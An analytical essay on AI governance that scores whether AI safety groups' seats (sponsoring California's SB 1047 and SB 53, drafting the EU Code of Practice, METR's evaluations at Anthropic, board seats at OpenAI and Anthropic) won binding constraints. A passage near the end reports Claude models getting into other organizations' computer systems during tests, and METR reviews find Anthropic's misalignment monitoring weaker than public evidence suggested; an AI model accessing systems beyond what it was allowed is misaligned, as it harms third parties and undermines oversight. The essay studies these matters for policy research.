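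The framework is hard to score because the administration has not published it. Officials reportedly completed it in early August. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, was suing to obtain information about it. In October, Conner still listed as an open question which models the framework covers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer has violated the framework or whether officials have applied it evenly.

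### A delay that nobody required

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January. It would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

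According to Amodei, the delay stopped Anthropic from doing something it would otherwise have done. That restriction was more direct than any in SB 53. But Anthropic chose the standard, judged whether it had met it, and could have resumed training the next day without penalty, so the delay meets only one of the three conditions for a binding constraint. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the delay significantly slowed Anthropic's work. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway.

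Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much later dangerous abilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a median of only two to three days, and suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so most of the 42 days are not lost. The delay could set Anthropic back considerably against its rivals while barely changing when dangerous abilities arrive.

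Anthropic also made a smaller promise. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. The wait is shorter than six weeks but would recur with every such model. Lifland projects that if developers kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates rely on modeling by the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate.

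Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release and its training or use inside the company. These limits would be fully binding because developers could not waive them and they would rule out profitable conduct. Lifland supports the blocking power but expects it to involve disputed judgment calls, since nobody can yet measure the risks well. That difficulty also makes it tempting for legislators to let developers set the thresholds, since developers know their models best, but they also have the most to lose from strict ones.

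SB 53 gives some legal force to a choice like Anthropic's. A large developer that lied about a safety delay could face a penalty for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it wrote the higher standard into its published framework, the attorney general could also sue it for starting the next training run too soon. The company could still avoid that lawsuit by amending the framework first and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

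## What have AI safety groups' seats produced so far?

AI safety groups have sponsored bills in California, helped draft the European Union's Code of Practice, evaluated models at a developer's invitation and sat on bodies with formal power over a company. A coder can record all these seats on one sheet. For each seat, the sheet should list what the group wanted beforehand, how the antagonist accepted it, what rule followed, whether the rule binds, and what suggests that the seat made a difference. A binding constraint is the proxy for new advantages, so a frank report or a well-informed official doesn't count as a gain, even if either proves useful.

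### Sponsoring a bill

In California, an outside organization can sponsor a bill by bringing the proposal to a legislator, helping to draft it and organizing support, but it has no vote. Sponsorship falls between consultation and negotiation on Gamson's list of signs of acceptance. The state grants the seat, but the sponsors ultimately want to change what AI developers do.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode AI; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Wiener weakened the bill that summer, partly in response to Anthropic, by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting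 the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred.

The legislature passed the bill with broad support. Tech Policy Press describes heavy opposition from technology groups, whose concerns Nancy Pelosi and other federal politicians from California echoed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security". If a coder had classified the case at the end of that year, the sponsors would have looked co-opted, because the legislature had dealt with them for months but no developer had to change anything.

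Newsom then set up a working group of experts, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and he expanded it in July. Encode AI (2025) welcomed the new provisions because they would "codify" the experts' recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, with a new partner, the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

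| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Legal under the act if the developer's own framework permits it |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety plan | Written and published, with redactions | Written and published, with redactions |
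| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who assess or manage the risks |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million, with no need to show harm |

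SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

Amendments to SB 53 in its last weeks created part of this gap. According to a California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. The earlier text would also have made public developers' risk assessments for models they use internally.

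Apart from the penalty, the table compares seven features, four of which survive in SB 53 in some form. A coder who counts provisions could therefore credit the sponsors with winning 57 percent of what they asked for. But the three that disappeared were the ones that could have stopped a release, forced a shutdown or let an outsider check the developer's account. A coder who gives those three most of the weight would say that most of the demand failed.

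The sponsors treated the law as a win. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) described the signing as the conclusion of "a multi-year campaign". KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* was less enthusiastic in its headline, and quoted Meta calling the law "a positive step". Newsom also presented the law as good for business in the headline of the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

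There is fairly good evidence that the sponsors' seat helped bring about the law, and weaker evidence that it shaped the law's content. Economic Security Project (2025), the parent organization of one sponsor, traces SB 53 to the working group that Newsom created after vetoing SB 1047. Without SB 1047, California would probably not have had SB 53 in 2025, though Wiener might have introduced SB 1047 without formal sponsors. The governor and the working group's experts largely determined what SB 53 could contain, and none of the sponsors led that group.

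Anthropic's role is less clear. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply from Amodei to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. Amodei writes that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and that many other parties had input. He has an obvious interest in that account, though Anthropic did support the bill while much of the industry was hostile to regulation.

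Calvin's criticisms also bear on what the sponsors won. One is that Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own safety policy, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. One would expect this weakness in a law that obliges developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. Calvin also objects to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei concedes that the company could have handled this better. If Congress passed a similar bill, a coder revisiting the case in five years might find that the sponsors had lost part of their gain.

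### Drafting the European code

The EU's AI Act left the details of its rules for general-purpose models to a Code of Practice. Nearly a thousand participants joined the drafting, including AI safety groups, other civil society organizations, developers and academics. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, chaired one group, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of another.

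Most safety groups were therefore consulted, while a few people close to them drafted the text. Those people served as individual experts, however, so a strict coder would not record their positions as inclusion of any group. Bengio's presumably considerable influence on the text would then not count as a result of a safety group's seat.

Independent testing is a good provision to trace because it affects who gets to check a developer's work. The AI Act does not clearly require it. A recital, which explains the law without imposing duties, refers to testing that may be internal or external, as appropriate. The drafters went further in their first draft, in November 2024. They asked providers to arrange sufficient independent expert testing before release but left open how much was sufficient. A second draft followed in December.

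By the third draft, in March 2025, outside assessment before release had become the default, with exceptions. Industry groups objected that the drafters were adding a duty the act did not contain. The final text of July 2025 keeps the default but narrows it from assessments of systemic risk to evaluations of the model. A provider can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process, or if the provider looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

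Safety groups gained something on this provision compared with the act, but lost something compared with the March draft. As with any lobbying campaign, the better baseline is the starting policy, here the act, so a coder should record a modest gain. The escape routes still matter in practice, because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model and a provider may search in good faith without finding one available.

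Other civil society groups did worse. The December draft required every provider of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the March draft made this optional. Assessment remained compulsory for the risks that safety groups stress most, such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. "Civil society" is too broad a category for coding this case, because groups with seats in the same process had quite different results.

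The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the process favored industry. Model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most civil society groups took part in large online meetings where they could do little more than vote for questions. The act also gives the two groups different roles. The Commission's AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and independent experts may "support the process". The Commission also had a practical reason to listen to providers, since a voluntary code that nobody signed would have been of little use.

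The published drafts show when the wording changed but not who changed it. The provision became firmer between November and March, then looser between March and July. This could reflect pressure from both sides, or drafters revising their own first attempt. To credit the safety groups' seats with any of the changes, a researcher would need the written comments from both the groups and the providers, and the chairs' notes on each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The act's duty to reduce risk binds all of them, but the specific promise of outside evaluation applies only to those that signed.

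### Evaluating models at the developer's invitation

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models for dangerous abilities. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organization, and had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by early 2023. That September it proposed that developers adopt responsible scaling policies, which set out the dangerous abilities a company could handle safely and when it would pause. Anthropic adopted one the same month. By Calvin's account, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, so METR may have lost part of what it had won.

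METR's recent work at Anthropic consists mostly of reviewing the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic shared drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and both sides revised their documents during the process. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a report on the danger that models could automate AI research. METR found Anthropic's conclusion inadequately supported and expected the company to change the public version. These revisions are evidence that METR influences what Anthropic writes about risk, but they don't show that it influences what Anthropic releases.

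*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) covers the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes in a high-stakes setting. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which included examples the company had left out of the public version. They did not examine Anthropic's systems for this review.

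Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

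The reviewers could not block anything. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR reports that the company's comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the review's conclusions.

By then Anthropic had offered METR much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced access close to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but kept the right to redact material in set categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Because the researchers remain METR staff,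 the arrangement comes close to what Gamson calls inclusion, but it gives them no part in decisions.

The new terms let METR see more, but in one early case they left the public with less to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than before, though METR also has more reason to be confident in it.

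METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automated research among the changes since its previous report. METR can dispute whether a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic sets it and decides what to do when a model crosses it.

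The clearest sign that METR's access made a difference is an incident that Anthropic's own search had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems, and had disclosed three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR then came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. The company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have found the missing set later anyway, but preparing for an outside reader exposed a fault in an internal check, which is good evidence that outside evaluation produces information.

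### Seats with formal power

Unlike an evaluator, a board member can vote. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and the foundation expected the partnership to give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. This is the clearest case of a safety organization obtaining a board seat at a leading developer. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at the foundation, joined the same year but did not represent it.

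A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and its board's first duty was to the organization's mission. On November 17, 2023, Toner and three other directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of not being consistently candid with the board. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board.

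The directors used the strongest power they had, and most of them lost their seats as a result. Their legal authority was never in serious doubt, but the staff and Microsoft, not the directors, controlled the skills and computing the company needed. The episode is a harsh example of a pattern seen in other settings, where groups with seats do better when they hold something the antagonist can't do without.

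It is less clear that the vote was about safety. In its March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review, OpenAI attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust and denied that concerns about product safety had caused it. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board could not have overseen safety properly, whatever its immediate reason for removing him.

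OpenAI has since created a different kind of safeguard, a Safety and Security Committee formed in May 2024. Altman was initially a member but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can delay a release until OpenAI addresses the committee's concerns. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments that preserved this power, so officials outside the company now have an interest in defending it. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

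A power that nobody has visibly used is hard to score. Managers may be fixing problems before the committee can object, in which case the power works invisibly, or they may have learned that the committee never objects. The committee's minutes would show which is true, as would a list of planned and actual release dates with the reasons for each delay.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's directors and hold no financial stake in it. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, was one of the first trustees in 2023. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in October 2026 as a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal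 Reserve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that this group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but no public record shows that it has removed one or that the directors it chose have outvoted management. It has also left some of that power unused. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the trust fills four of the seven board seats, but that one of the four had been vacant since a resignation in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, with ties broken by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until the trust filled the seat, its directors could not win a vote that Amodei and the other two opposed. The agreement that governs the trust was not public, so outsiders could not see how shareholders might dissolve it.

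Anthropic's planned IPO would change the balance again. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust would keep its majority of board seats, while a single share belonging to the seven co-founders would carry 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never before held extra voting power.

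Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The trust could still gain power over time, because its share does not expire, while the founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They could not order a delay in training, for example, but they could replace directors who refused to order one, unless the founders and employees overruled them.

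### The coding sheet

| Seat | Demand before the seat | Acceptance | Resulting rule | Does it bind? | Evidence that the seat mattered | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors in California | SB 1047: limits on release, audits, shutdown | Consultation and some negotiation | SB 53 | In part | Fairly good for the law's existence, weak for its content | Full response if part of the demand is enough; otherwise co-optation |
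| Safety groups in the EU drafting | No joint list; scored here on independent testing | Consultation | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | In part, for signatories | Weak | Full response, narrowly |
| METR at Anthropic | No clear list before its first tests; a commitment to pause from 2023 | Consultation, then close to inclusion | None | No | Good for information, none for a constraint | Co-optation |
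| Open Philanthropy on OpenAI's board | Influence over safety and governance | Inclusion, 2017 to 2021 | None known | No | Little public evidence | Co-optation |
| OpenAI's safety committee | None from a challenger | None | Power to delay a release | Possibly | No public record of use | Not a challenge |
| Anthropic's trust | None from a challenger | None | Choice of most directors | Not so far | Appointments only | Not a challenge |

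Readers may disagree most with the last two rows. Gamson's scheme requires a challenger with a constituency, and neither body represents one, although people who worry about AI safety did, in a loose sense, gain power in both companies. Anthropic's founders designed the trust themselves. A coder who treats the whole AI safety community as a single challenger would code both cases as inclusion and then have to record two more seats without a demonstrated constraint.

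Whether to include METR is also open to question. It does not mobilize people, and another coder could reasonably exclude it as an unpaid technical contractor. The sheet includes it because it proposed a rule for developers' conduct and because safety advocates treat its access as a gain for their side. Classifying the result as co-optation is not a judgment about METR's independence. Its October review was sharply critical, which would usually be out of character for a group that had been absorbed.

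The evidence in the OpenAI row depends on when the case ends. A coder who treats Toner as continuing Open Philanthropy's seat would extend the case to November 2023 and record that she helped the board use its greatest power, removing the CEO. The cell would stay the same, since Altman's removal imposed no lasting requirement on the company, but the evidence that the seat carried real power would be much stronger.

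How the California and Brussels cases are classified depends on how much of a gain is enough. If partial constraints count, both are full responses. If the coder requires most of the original program, the California sponsors' result drops to co-optation. The European result could also drop if the coder chose a provision that fared worse than outside testing. Both seats that led to partial constraints were in lawmaking, and the company seats led to none. With so few cases, this may be chance. It may also follow from the definition, because a legislature can produce an enforceable rule and an invitation from a company can't.

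### Information or legitimacy?

Amodei makes the fullest case for seats inside companies. He has described embedded evaluators as the key step toward verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. In his reply to Calvin, he defends a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier raises standards for the whole industry. On this view, a voluntary arrangement helps prepare for law by showing that outsiders can do the work without leaking secrets and by giving legislators a practice to copy.

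California offers some support, since SB 53 turned a voluntary practice of the major developers into a legal duty. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, told KQED that her group was "incredibly proud" of its work on the law with Wiener and Newsom. Encode still spoke out after taking part, as Calvin's attacks on Anthropic a year later show. But Encode got its seat from a state senator, and an organization whose access depends on Anthropic has more to lose by attacking the company.

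*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is not independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and although it refuses cash from those companies, it accepts free use of their models, which is worth a good deal of money. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. METR told the press it has about 35, and Gyges believes few of them work directly on evaluations. Gyges gives less weight to the fact that Anthropic can ask METR to leave, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator. If these objections hold, calling the arrangement a check gives Anthropic legitimacy it hasn't earned and may weaken the demand for real oversight.

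The point about dismissal describes METR's powers accurately, but it has been less accurate as a prediction that METR will be lenient with Anthropic. Anthropic expanded METR's access after the critical review of May 2026, and METR published two more sets of awkward findings that autumn. These few months of tolerance are modest evidence, though, because METR has so far agreed each time that the overall risk was low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that called a profitable model too dangerous to release.

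In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued from their experience of holding seats that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments have to regulate. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes safety-minded developers. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who justifies building a dangerous technology by promising to do it more safely than rivals takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that force the race. If he is right, seats do harm when they make the race look acceptable, even if every evaluator is honest.

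Both sides may be right about the mechanism they describe, since the same report can inform a regulator and reassure a voter. They disagree about which effect is larger, and several kinds of evidence would help settle that question.

The most direct way to tell whether a seat changes policy would be a register of objections. Before each major release, an evaluator would file its concerns with a third party, along with the developer's planned release date and safeguards. After a year or two, anyone could see how often the developer changed its plans, and whether it did so when the change was expensive. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell a developer that fixes problems quietly from one that ignores them.

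What happens in legislatures matters as much. Defenders should expect later laws to turn invited evaluation into a right of inspection that a developer can't revoke, and expect developers with evaluators to support those laws. Critics should expect the same companies to cite their evaluators as a reason why no law is needed. A researcher could test this by comparing what each company asked for in testimony and lobbying letters before and after it let evaluators in. There are at least four companies to compare, since METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

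An experiment could test the claim about legitimacy on its own. Researchers would describe an AI company to a sample of voters, tell a random half that outside evaluators work in its offices, and ask everyone whether the government should be able to block its releases. If support were 60 percent without the information and 55 percent with it, the study would need about 1,500 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same experiment with legislators' staff would be more informative but harder to run, because there are far fewer of them than voters. Telling a third group that the evaluators have also criticized the company in public would show whether a critical report undoes the reassurance the seat provides.
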